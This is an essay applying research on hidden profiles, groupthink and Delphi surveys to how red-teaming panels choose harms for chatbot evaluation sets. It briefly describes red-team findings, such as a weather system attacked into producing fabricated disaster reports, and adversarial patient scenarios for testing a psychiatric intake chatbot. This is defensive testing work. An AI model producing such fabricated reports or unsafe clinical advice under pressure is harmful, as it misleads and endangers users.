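When members had only part of the information, discussion slightly reduced support for the best candidate, A. Groups mostly chose whoever had the most supporters at the start. Across all conditions, the majority's candidate won in 24 of the 25 groups where three of the four members initially agreed. Seven groups with partial information chose A, but each had started with at least two members who preferred A. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help A.

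Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to one. Memory tests before and after the discussion fit this explanation. After discussion, members of groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

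Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. The effect is large whether "eight times" refers to probability or odds, but its size differs. If groups with full information succeed 80% of the time, groups with divided information would succeed 10% of the time under the first reading and 33% under the second.

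The preference for shared facts doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort or training. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups still chose the worse option most of the time when members were given the same goals and paid for good decisions. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* describes the same preference among medical teams.

Inviting more people is not a reliable solution either. Larger groups tend to talk for longer but spend more of that time on facts everyone already knows. When Tausczik and Huang tested online groups of 4 to 32 people, medium-sized discussions worked best. The larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

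Whether the members know each other may matter more. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three identify a suspect from a set of clues. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups with at least two members who knew each other did best when important clues were not given to everyone. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, whereas acquaintances pooled what they knew. Strangers seated together for 90 minutes at a red-teaming event may therefore benefit less from being a mixed group than people who already know each other would.

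Drawing out unshared facts seems to help a group decide well, but mentioning them may not be enough. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended on how much unshared information it discussed, not on how much shared information. But in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants who were given partial information and then a written discussion containing every fact hardly ever found the best option. They seem to have judged the new facts by the preference they had already formed. A facilitator might therefore do well to collect everyone's facts before asking anyone for a preference.

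### A harm that only one profession knows

None of these experiments asked people to write prompts, so applying them to red-teaming is an inference. Suppose the supermarket's panel meets to choose three harms to test. All four members have read about chatbots that ignore allergies, invent cooking temperatures or suggest poisonous mushrooms, but only the dietitian knows about honey. Any of the four might bring up a familiar harm, and the others will recognise it. If the dietitian does mention honey, the others can't support the point from their own knowledge and may think the risk is minor. The panel could then agree on three harms without argument and leave honey out.

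The experiments probably exaggerate this risk for a panel that only has to collect prompts. The students had to agree on one candidate, so an unshared fact mattered only if it changed several people's minds. An evaluation set can hold hundreds of prompts, so the dietitian can add one about honey without persuading anyone else. The risk is greater when a panel has to shorten a list or choose categories, as participants in the Singapore exercise did when they voted on three kinds of bias for each country. A prejudice that only one participant knew well could have lost that vote even if it was the most damaging.

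### Janis's theory of groupthink

Hidden profiles concern what members know, but Irving Janis was more interested in what they are willing to say or even think. In the early 1970s he compared American foreign policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with successes such as the Marshall Plan. He concluded that close-knit groups of advisers had wanted agreement so much that they stopped examining their plans properly.

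Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the theory in its developed form:

- Conditions: The group must be cohesive. Groupthink becomes more likely if it is also cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a solution, lacks methodical procedures and has members with similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, especially after recent failures or when nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's.
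- Symptoms: Members feel invulnerable, assume that they are morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, believe that everyone agrees and put pressure on anyone who does not. Some become "mindguards", who protect the group from unwelcome information.
- Remedies: The leader invites objections and holds back their own view at first. Members consult trusted colleagues, outside experts challenge the plan, subgroups meet separately, and the whole group holds a "second-chance" meeting before it commits itself.

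Janis expected groups with these symptoms to consider few options, look for little new information and make no plans for failure. He argues in *Group think* that members usually suppress critical thoughts because they have taken on the group's norms and want to believe that its proposals are sound, not because they are afraid to speak. He calls this suppression "non-deliberate".

Groupthink could affect a red team of four engineers who built a chatbot together and are testing it a week before launch, after their manager has told them that it is safe. They may go through the familiar attacks, dismiss the one odd result as a fluke and honestly report that they found nothing serious.

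### How well the theory has held up

Janis developed his theory from cases whose outcomes he knew, which is a weak basis for a theory about causes. As Aldag and Fuller point out, people who learn that a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews later attempts to test Janis's groupthink theory on historical cases. In the most ambitious, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) studied ten decisions and agreed with Janis about which of his original seven cases involved groupthink. They found that the pursuit of agreement was strongly linked to faulty procedures but only weakly linked to cohesion and stress. However, they relied on books and articles whose writers already knew how the decisions had turned out.

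In 1989, McCauley re-examined eight decisions and found cohesion and outside threats in all of them, including the two without groupthink, so those conditions could not explain why groupthink occurred in the other six. By Aldag and Fuller's count, the six remaining conditions were present 21 times and absent 15 times across the six groupthink decisions. Without Watergate, where all six were present, the count is 15 to 15. The jury in the drug trial of the carmaker John DeLorean met most of Janis's conditions but showed no symptoms of groupthink. The researchers who studied the jury attributed this to its methodical procedure.

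Researchers can create the conditions for groupthink in laboratory experiments, but these experiments provide little support for the role of cohesion, the condition Janis thought essential. Esser reviews eleven studies, some of which made groups more cohesive by putting friends together or by telling members that they were compatible. Cohesion had weak, mixed or no effects. In Leana's 1985 experiment, members of *less* cohesive groups held back more, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict someone they know.

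The results for leaders are more consistent. Four studies found what Janis predicted, and a fifth had mixed results. Flowers, for example, trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to encourage discussion. The groups with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. But Aldag and Fuller object that this is true almost by definition, since a group will explore fewer alternatives if its leader discourages it from exploring them.

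It is also unclear whether such groups make worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) report in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that few experiments have found that they do. The two reviews describe one experiment differently. Turner and Pratkanis list Callaway and Esser's 1984 study among those that found no harm to decisions. Esser, who co-wrote it, accepts that the original analysis found nothing, but reports that cohesive groups without good procedures made the worst decisions once the researchers regrouped participants by how cohesive they said their groups were. This result deserves less confidence because it appeared only after the regrouping.

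Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, and Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model or supported every part it tested. Defenders can reasonably object that students discussing an imaginary problem are unlike a president's advisers in a crisis. Janis himself apparently thought experiments "sterile and artificial", as Aldag writes in an article for the British Psychological Society. But if the experiments are too artificial to disprove the theory, the case for it depends on historical accounts, which have their own problems. Esser thinks it is too early to judge. The complete chain from cohesion through eight symptoms to disaster seems unproven, though some of its links seem plausible, especially the influence of leaders on discussion.

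### Conformity without groupthink

People can follow a majority without these conditions. Stasser and Titus's randomly formed groups had no crisis and no leader, yet they nearly always adopted the view that most members held at the start. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with strangers who unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. A single dissenter can free others to say what they think, even if the dissenter is wrong.

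The evidence that group members conform and neglect unshared facts is much stronger than the evidence for groupthink as a whole. An organiser who assumes that a panel of strangers is safe from these problems is relying on the weakest part of Janis's theory, the claim that cohesion leads to groupthink.

It also matters whether people who conform have changed their minds. McCauley saw signs of public agreement without private belief in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, but not in the other four cases he classed as groupthink. In Leana's experiment, groups tended to accept a solution that a forceful leader had proposed early, although members privately agreed with it less. Private or anonymous contributions could help people who still have doubts, but would do less for those who have been persuaded that their doubts were silly.

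### Comparing the remedies

A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever they personally believe. Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants decided on compensation in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that it should be low. In some conditions the third argued for high compensation, and participants believed either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical either way. Participants then listed their thoughts.

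Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, assigning someone to play devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their own study, they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A real dissenter was more helpful than a devil's advocate, whether or not participants knew what the advocate actually believed. Nemeth suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

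Having a devil's advocate may still be better than having no dissenter. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. These results are compatible with Nemeth's, because she compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, while this study compared them with free discussion.

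An organiser can't order sincere disagreement, but can invite people who are likely to disagree. For a red team, that might mean a critic of the company or a nurse who has complained about the product. These people also need to know something the other members don't. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, supporters of candidates B and C disagreed sincerely, but their groups still overlooked A, the best candidate.

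Writing private notes before the discussion needs fewer resources and avoids waiting for a turn to speak, which reduces the number of ideas in groups that talk. PsyBlog, summarising a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, says that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. But Stasser and Titus had every student write down what they remembered for the experimenters before talking, and the bias towards shared facts was still strong. The notes would probably help more if a facilitator collected them and showed every item to the panel, so that the dietitian did not have to decide whether honey was worth mentioning.

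The same summary recommends making members aware of one another, and it seems sensible to tell a panel who knows about what. If the engineers know that the dietitian works with infants, they can ask her about infant feeding. Introducing her by that subject is probably safer than listing her degrees and prizes, which could inhibit the others, as in Collaros and Anderson's brainstorming experiment.

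Having the leader speak last has more experimental support than the other ways of running a discussion, but the experiments compared whole styles of leadership, so they don't show how much speaking order matters by itself. Still, the practice requires no extra resources, and a manager who opens by saying that the chatbot seems safe gives everyone a position to defend. Anonymity goes further by hiding who the leader is, which is one of the main reasons for using a Delphi survey.

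### Whose objections count

These remedies assume the organisation wants to hear about harms. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and several described managers who did not welcome what they found. One interviewee's team had attacked a weather prediction system and produced fabricated disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might attract users on social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The managers wanted the "blue team", which defends the system, to win. Another interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that a blue-team victory would save a lot of trouble.

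Such managers had practical reasons to object. Red-teaming often began only after engineers had finished the software, so a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late release. The red-teamers also tended to have little standing. One government project set six junior red-teamers against seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The weather team's members had found the problem and reported it, so their case was neither groupthink nor a hidden profile. Private notes would not have helped, because the managers objected to the finding itself.

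Other interviews describe situations more like those in the experiments. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. On a social media company's team, four members each monitored a separate list of keywords, and their discussions covered only those words, so a harm that one of them had noticed elsewhere would not have come up.

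High-status experts can also crowd out users' knowledge. An engineer who worked on a therapy chatbot said that the psychologists advising the team did not understand how generative AI worked. Their questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or tiresome when a chatbot asked the questions, so the team had to shorten them. A panel that deferred to the psychologists might have missed this problem.

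The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through others' recommendations, more than half had under a year's experience, and most of the incidents come from one person's account, without the manager's side. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming earlier in development, when changes are easier to make. That would remove one reason to resist a finding, but an intern would still have to convince a senior engineer that the finding mattered.

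## What Delphi rounds do to expert judgments

A Delphi survey removes some of the pressures of a meeting, because the experts never meet and nobody knows whose answer is whose. But the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, which can also sway people. Researchers have studied its effects since the 1960s, mostly by asking questions with numerical answers they could check.

### From atomic bombs to almanac questions

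*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a study that RAND had kept secret for about a decade. Dalkey and Helmer had asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

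The experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. In the first, they gave a number and their reasoning, and the estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. In later ones, they said which factors mattered and what further data would help. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on data that individual experts had requested and considerations they had raised, without naming them. The experts then revised their estimates, which ended up between 167 and 360. The highest estimate went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody ever learned whether the final range was right.

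The procedure later became more standardised. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, sets out four questionnaires that use the interquartile range, the middle half of the answers. Experts first give an estimate, then see the range. Anyone outside it may revise or defend their answer, and the remaining rounds repeat this with the new information. The group's answer is usually the median of the final round.

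In 1968, RAND began testing whether this made answers more accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments with groups of 11 to 30 students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students made informed guesses at figures they didn't know but the experimenters could look up in almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they usually saw only the median and quartiles (the ends of the middle half) of the group's answers.

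Individual guesses at the same figure often differed by a factor of 10,000, but they moved closer together after feedback. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. The improvement was small but fairly consistent, as none of the eleven groups had more medians worsen than improve.

The improvement seems to have required feedback. In two other tests, students answered the same 20 questions again without seeing the group's answers. After a day's break, nine medians were better and nine were worse. After half an hour, four were better and seven were worse.

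### How a correct answer can disappear

An average improvement can hide cases in which the feedback pulls the best-informed person away from the truth. Suppose five people at the supermarket estimate how many of 100 questions about feeding babies its chatbot will answer unsafely. The dietitian says 40, which later testing will confirm.

| | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Lawyer | Manager | Dietitian | Median | Quartiles |
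|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 40 | 8 | 6 and 12 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 7 and 10 |

After round one, everyone learns that the median is 8 and that the middle half of the answers lies between 6 and 12. The dietitian can see that her answer of 40 is far outside this range, but the others cannot tell from these figures that anyone answered so high. She wonders whether she has misread the question and lowers her estimate to 20. The others move slightly towards 8.

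In the second round, the median is as wrong as before, and the mean has moved away from the truth, from 14 to 10.2. But the gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 36 to 14, so someone who saw only this round would think the panel was fairly sure of itself.

Dalkey points out that if everyone on a panel moves towards the median without crossing it, they will agree more but the median will not change. It can improve only if some people move past it. Some did in the experiments, and Dalkey found that both the median and the true answer seemed to attract people, but that the median attracted them much more strongly. The spread of answers shrank by more than the gain in accuracy justified, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

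The example is deliberately unfavourable to Delphi. With almanac questions, an answer far from everyone else's is more often a bad guess than a sign of special knowledge, so moving towards the middle usually helps. But organisers invite a dietitian because she may know something the others don't. An organiser should therefore keep the first-round answers and look at the outliers before anyone can revise them.

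### Comparisons with averages and meetings

Delphi takes more work than asking people once and averaging their answers, so it needs to produce better judgments to justify the effort. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Members of the review's "statistical groups" answer separately and never see each other's answers, like the nominal groups in brainstorming research.

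| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

This is a good record, although the comparison with interacting groups rests on only eight studies and a tally does not show how large the differences were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. They also warn that laboratory Delphi differs from the original in important ways, which makes it hard to generalise. RAND's bomb panel exchanged data and considerations over several weeks, whereas Dalkey's students mostly saw three numbers.

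Graefe and Armstrong (2011) ran a broader comparison of ordinary meetings, the nominal group technique, Delphi and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose prices serve as the group's estimate. The study had 227 participants, with eleven groups using each method, and each group gave percentage answers to ten factual questions. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while the markets did worse than the meetings on three. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of participants' earlier estimates, which the nominal group technique and the markets barely improved on. Participants still preferred the methods that let them talk in person.

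The task did not give participants different facts, so it could not show how well each method draws out information that only one member has. For a mixed panel of red-teamers, drawing out such information may matter more than a small difference in accuracy on questions that everyone can estimate about equally well.

Dalkey's comparisons of Delphi with meetings were less decisive than Delphi's later reputation might suggest. In one, groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others in discussion. The questionnaires gave the better answer to 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance. In another, 23 people received a round of feedback and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four. The discussion that followed improved nine and worsened eight, so it changed more medians than feedback did but brought almost no net gain.

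### Sackman's criticism and the replies

RAND also published the best-known attack on its own method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 studies and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended that companies and governments stop using it until someone had established its principles by experiment.

Sackman objected mainly to the consensus that Delphi produces. He argued that experts learn the "correct" answer from the feedback and are rewarded for moving toward it. He compared this with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people in a dark room watched a stationary point of light that appeared to move. Their estimates of the movement varied when they judged alone, but soon converged once they heard each other's. Sackman thought holdouts in a Delphi survey also have a reason to give way because their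 disagreement could mean another tedious round for everyone.

Another experiment he cites shows how strongly a number can anchor answers. In the 1930s, Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict how many members the American Communist Party would have in 1936. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor later gave the same people membership figures for past years that were five times too high, and the middle half of their new predictions ran from 160,000 to 180,000. They now agreed closely, but their answers were still about five times too high. People who received the true figures mostly predicted between 30,000 and 40,000. McGregor's participants saw supposed facts rather than other people's opinions, so this was not a Delphi survey, but it shows that agreement proves little when everyone has started from the same number.

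Sackman also objected to the questions and the speed at which people answered them. One example was the question of when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. An expert could reasonably answer with the sixteenth century, if printed books count, or with a date after 2000. As a panellist, Sackman answered a 207-item questionnaire in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per item, and had no confidence in the results. But Dalkey's students did best with about 30 seconds per question and slightly worse with one or two minutes. Dalkey warned against applying that finding to harder questions, which presumably include whether a chatbot's advice could hurt a child.

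In Sackman's view, Delphi also makes it easy to avoid responsibility. The organiser can claim to have only reported what the panel thought, each panellist can blame unnamed others, and the client can deny any involvement. The anonymity that helps a junior employee criticise the company's product also lets an expert answer carelessly without consequences.

Peter Goldschmidt and Joseph Coates defended Delphi in 1975. Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies had been poor but argued that Sackman had confused the method with its bad applications. Coates thought Sackman had missed the point, because people turn to Delphi for considered judgment on matters where scientific data are not available. Goldschmidt's reply works well against the complaint about vague questions, since an organiser can write better ones, but it is weaker against the complaint about conformity, because the feedback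 that causes conformity is part of the method. If Coates is right that Delphi provides judgment rather than data, organisers should stop presenting a narrow range of answers as if it were a precise measurement.

Sackman was also right that some of the favourable experiments had been unfair to meetings. In a 1966 study by Robert Campbell, Delphi panels forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that could talk. But the groups that talked had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable, conditions few real committees work under. Sackman cites a study of software costs in which groups that met did substantially better than Delphi. He recalls that Helmer asked seven panellists to predict the American presidential election of 1952. After four rounds they agreed on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

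The tally that Rowe and Wright later compiled suggests that Delphi improves estimates on average, which is hard to reconcile with Sackman's wish to abandon the method. His criticism does undermine the habit of treating agreement in the last round as evidence in itself.

### Who changes their mind

Delphi should work best when the people who know least change their answers most. Dalkey's results partly fit this. The people he called "holdouts", who kept their first answer, had usually started out more accurate than the "swingers", who changed theirs. If the swingers move towards the group's average, they also move towards the holdouts, and the group improves.

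But distance from the median best predicted who would change their answer, so holdouts tended to be people who were already close to it. In the supermarket example, the lawyer is a holdout only because her guess happened to be in the middle. The rule helps on average, but it fails when most of the panel lacks the same piece of knowledge.

A panellist's confidence is a poor guide to whether they should revise their answer. Some of Dalkey's students rated their own competence on each question, and those who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the group as a whole. But when a group's average rating on a question was high, its median answer tended to be closer to the truth. An organiser could therefore use self-ratings to find the questions on which a panel is weak, but should be wary of using them to choose whose answers to trust.

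Rowe, Wright and McColl studied majority influence, expertise and confidence in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005). Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology behind these influences in *Improving the Delphi process* (2011). They argue that anonymity leaves some pressure to agree, because people may still want to fit in or may treat the majority's view as information. A panellist's confidence can also show in an anonymous answer, and a very assured explanation may make them seem important whether or not they know much about the subject.

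Some participants see their score changes as the result of reconsidering rather than giving in to the group. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) collected 2,298 reasons that participants in three surveys gave for changing a score. The most common reason was having had time to reflect (482 mentions), followed by "vicarious thinking", or considering the matter from someone else's position (424). Participants attributed about two thirds of their vicarious thinking to seeing others' scores. A doctor who sees that patients rate fatigue as very important may reconsider for good reasons. But these reasons are self-reported, and few people would write that they wanted to fit in. Dalkey's students also had time to reflect in the tests without feedback, and it did not make their groups more accurate.

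Evidence is mixed on whether organisers should send reasons as well as numbers. Bolger and Wright favour fuller reasoning in the feedback so that people can judge arguments on their merits. Dalkey asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half to explain them and sent the explanations to everyone, but this did not make answers more accurate. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics or no feedback, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

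The kind of reason given may explain part of the difference. Dalkey's students exchanged opinions about figures that none of them knew. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, and accuracy rose significantly. Telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which gave them no median to aim for, worked no better than the usual feedback. For the supermarket, this suggests circulating the dietitian's fact about honey, not just the news that someone gave a high estimate. The organiser could collect such facts in the first round and circulate them before asking for any estimates, since people may discount a fact once they have formed a view, as in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

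### When dissenters leave

A panel can also move towards agreement without anyone changing their mind. Delphi surveys can take months, and some experts stop replying. Their leaving brings the panel closer to agreement if their views were more extreme than those of the experts who stayed. Bardecki reported in 1984 that people with more extreme views were more likely to drop out, perhaps because they were tired of defending them.

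Dropout between Delphi rounds can produce a consensus even when no expert changes their rating. Suppose 100 experts rate a harm, 80 as minor and 20 as serious, and the organisers have defined consensus as 85% agreement. Before the second round, eight of the first group and ten of the second drop out, and everyone else gives the same rating as before. Now 72 of the 82 remaining experts, or 88%, rate the harm as minor, which meets the threshold for consensus.

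The organisers could not detect this from the response rate, which is high at 82%. They would need to compare the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They could also report the change in opinion only for people who completed both rounds, which in this example would be zero.

### Discussion between private estimates

Delphi's ban on discussion prevents a forceful speaker from dominating, but it also makes misunderstandings hard to clear up. If the manager counted only answers that could kill a baby and the dietitian counted anything a paediatrician would object to, their numbers of 12 and 40 do not really conflict, and they could sort this out in a minute in a meeting.

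The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne helped to develop, combines private estimates with discussion. Its name stands for the four steps:

1. Investigate: Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then says how likely it is that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. Discuss: The facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names. The experts talk about what the question means, what evidence they have and why they differ. They do not have to agree.
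3. Estimate: Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate: The facilitator combines these mathematically, for example by averaging them, so no one has to negotiate a group answer.

Asking for the limits before the best estimate is meant to reduce anchoring, because people who start with a single number tend to set their limits too close to it. In the second round, the dietitian can keep her answer of 40 without arguing for it further, and the average will include it.

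Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a 2018 study. They randomly divided 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef into eight groups, which worked remotely and estimated the outcomes of 14 future events there. When the researchers later scored the estimates against the actual outcomes, pooled estimates almost always did better than individual ones, and both kinds improved after discussion. Discussion also helped clear up ambiguities in the questions. Because all the participants followed the protocol, the study can't separate the effect of talking from that of seeing other people's estimates or looking up more evidence.

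IDEA has two advantages over an ordinary meeting for judging a chatbot's answers. The private first estimates record what each person thought before hearing the others, and the private second estimates make it easier to disagree with a manager. But the discussion may still dwell on what everyone already knows, and an expert who speaks is effectively no longer anonymous.

### Rating a list and making one

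Nearly all of these experiments gave people a question and scored the answer. Panels building adversarial evaluation sets make similar judgments when they decide which prompts to keep or whether a response is harmful. The evidence applies only indirectly even to these decisions, because whether a joke is harmful may have no correct answer, unlike the number of telephones in Africa. Dalkey noted that the experiments dealt only with facts, and that people hardly converge after feedback when they say how they personally feel about something.

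Writing the set also requires someone to think of the harms. A classic Delphi survey can help if it begins with an open question, such as "What could go wrong when parents ask this chatbot about food?" This first round is effectively a nominal group. The British Psychological Society's *The Delphi method* describes the method as particularly useful where there is little research, because the participants supply the ideas that later rounds evaluate. Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, in *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment*, also treat generating the issues as part of setting up a survey.

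The facilitator then has to condense the answers into a questionnaire of reasonable length. If one person writes "honey for babies", another "raw eggs in pregnancy" and a third "wrong allergy advice", the facilitator may merge them into "unsafe dietary advice". Panelists will then rate that phrase in every later round, without ever having rated the specific examples.

Later Delphi rounds can remove harms that few experts know about. Many surveys keep only items that a set share of the panel considers important. A harm that only one expert in twenty knows about starts with 5% support, and it stays in only if a line or two of text persuades enough of the others. This makes sense for a clinical guideline, which should contain only recommendations that most experts support. An evaluation set can include harms that only one expert knows about, so its organiser could keep every item and use the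 later ratings only to decide how many prompts each one gets.

A modified Delphi avoids some of this work by starting with a list. If the list comes from a careful review, it may be more complete than anything a panel would produce in an hour. Sackman complained that Delphi questionnaires were often haphazard collections of items, and wanted organisers to build them from a systematic classification of the field. But a supplied list anchors the panel. People who receive 24 well-defined categories will mostly think about those 24, much as students who saw typical ideas for improving their university stayed within familiar topics. An "other" box at the end helps only if people still have the energy and imagination to use it.

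### 272 experts and 24 risks

In MIT's 2026 survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and weapons. The list and its definitions came from an existing taxonomy, the AI Risk Repository. The experts included university researchers, policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk in large companies.

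For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. They made each estimate twice, once assuming that organisations would carry on as they are and once assuming that organisations would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

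The experts estimated an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed. With precautions, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 remained above 5%. The experts also judged which industries were most exposed. They agreed more about industries at either end of the scale, such as national security and accommodation, than about those in between.

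A small group could hardly provide a comparison this detailed. An organiser with a limited budget could use it to decide which areas deserve more prompts, and the two scenarios suggest where experts think ordinary precautions would help least. Because all the experts rated the same definitions, their answers are also easier to compare than 272 separate lists.

The probabilities need more caution. They are averages, and an average can hide a split. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nobody on the panel believes anything close to that. A large panel does not prevent this or correct an error that most of the experts share. Until the forecast period ends, nobody can score the forecasts as Dalkey scored his students' answers. The definition of catastrophe also combines very different events, since $100 billion in fraud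 losses would count, as would a million deaths.

The survey provides even less information about which harms are missing from the list. The honey prompt could belong under false information, exposure to unsafe content or overreliance on AI, but a high rating for any of these would not make anyone think of honey. A ranking by catastrophic potential might even lead the supermarket away from such a prompt, since bad advice about porridge is unlikely to kill a million people or cost $100 billion.

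The choice of experts also limits what the ratings can show. The panel concluded that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but MIT's description of the panel mentions researchers, officials and corporate risk managers, and no one recruited as an ordinary user. As with the panels that rated surgery, different members might have given different ratings. They might also have suggested different risks, but only if the organisers had asked for suggestions before handing out the list.

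## A Delphi panel behind a psychiatric safety test

The experts in MIT's survey rated a list that others had finished. Some organisers also let a panel merge, reword and add entries, and the changes give a rough record of what the experts contributed. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used such a panel in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* to build a safety test for a chatbot that interviews psychiatric patients.

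The researchers, led by a team at Google DeepMind, used simulated interviews to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The chatbot asks about a patient's symptoms and history, then submits possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a judgment of how urgently the patient needs care. To find out whether training had made it safer, the researchers tested the trained and untrained versions on 256 adversarial presentations. Each describes a patient who makes a safe interview difficult, for example by hiding a crisis, inventing symptoms or pressing for an unsafe prescription. Two Delphi panels had decided the categories on which these patients are based.

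### What the experts changed

The organisers based the first list of risks on five classifications of medical errors and safety incidents, including those of the World Health Organization and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. They also drew on research about diagnostic mistakes, communication between patients and doctors, and attacks against language models. They kept the risks that could matter in a text conversation and sent them to 16 clinicians from psychiatry, primary care, emergency medicine, surgery, clinical informatics and patient safety.

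In the first round, the clinicians rated each risk from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and how distinct it was from the others. The organisers had set rules in advance for revising the list based on these ratings. Thirteen clinicians completed the second round. They saw the first-round statistics and a summary of the changes, then rated the revised list of 21 risks. No risk scored low enough to require another merger or a removal, though the organisers adjusted some of the wording again.

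The second panel covered what Schmidgall and colleagues call relational competencies, the skills a chatbot needs when, for example, a user falls in love with it or wants it to agree that recovery is impossible. The panel had 14 experts from fields such as clinical psychology, digital mental health, trauma and crisis intervention. The organisers drew the panel's starting list from research on harm caused by therapy, reports of AI incidents and existing clinical guidance.

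| | Clinical safety risks | Relational competencies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in round one | 16 | 14 |
| Experts in round two | 13 | 11 |
| Entries at the start | Probably 25 | 20 |
| Merged | Six mergers | Two entries into one |
| Reworded after round one | 4 | 8 |
| Added | 2 | 5 |
| Removed | None reported | 2, then 4 more |
| Entries at the end | 21 | 18 |

(The study does not give the first panel's starting number. The figure of 25 assumes that each merger joined two entries.)

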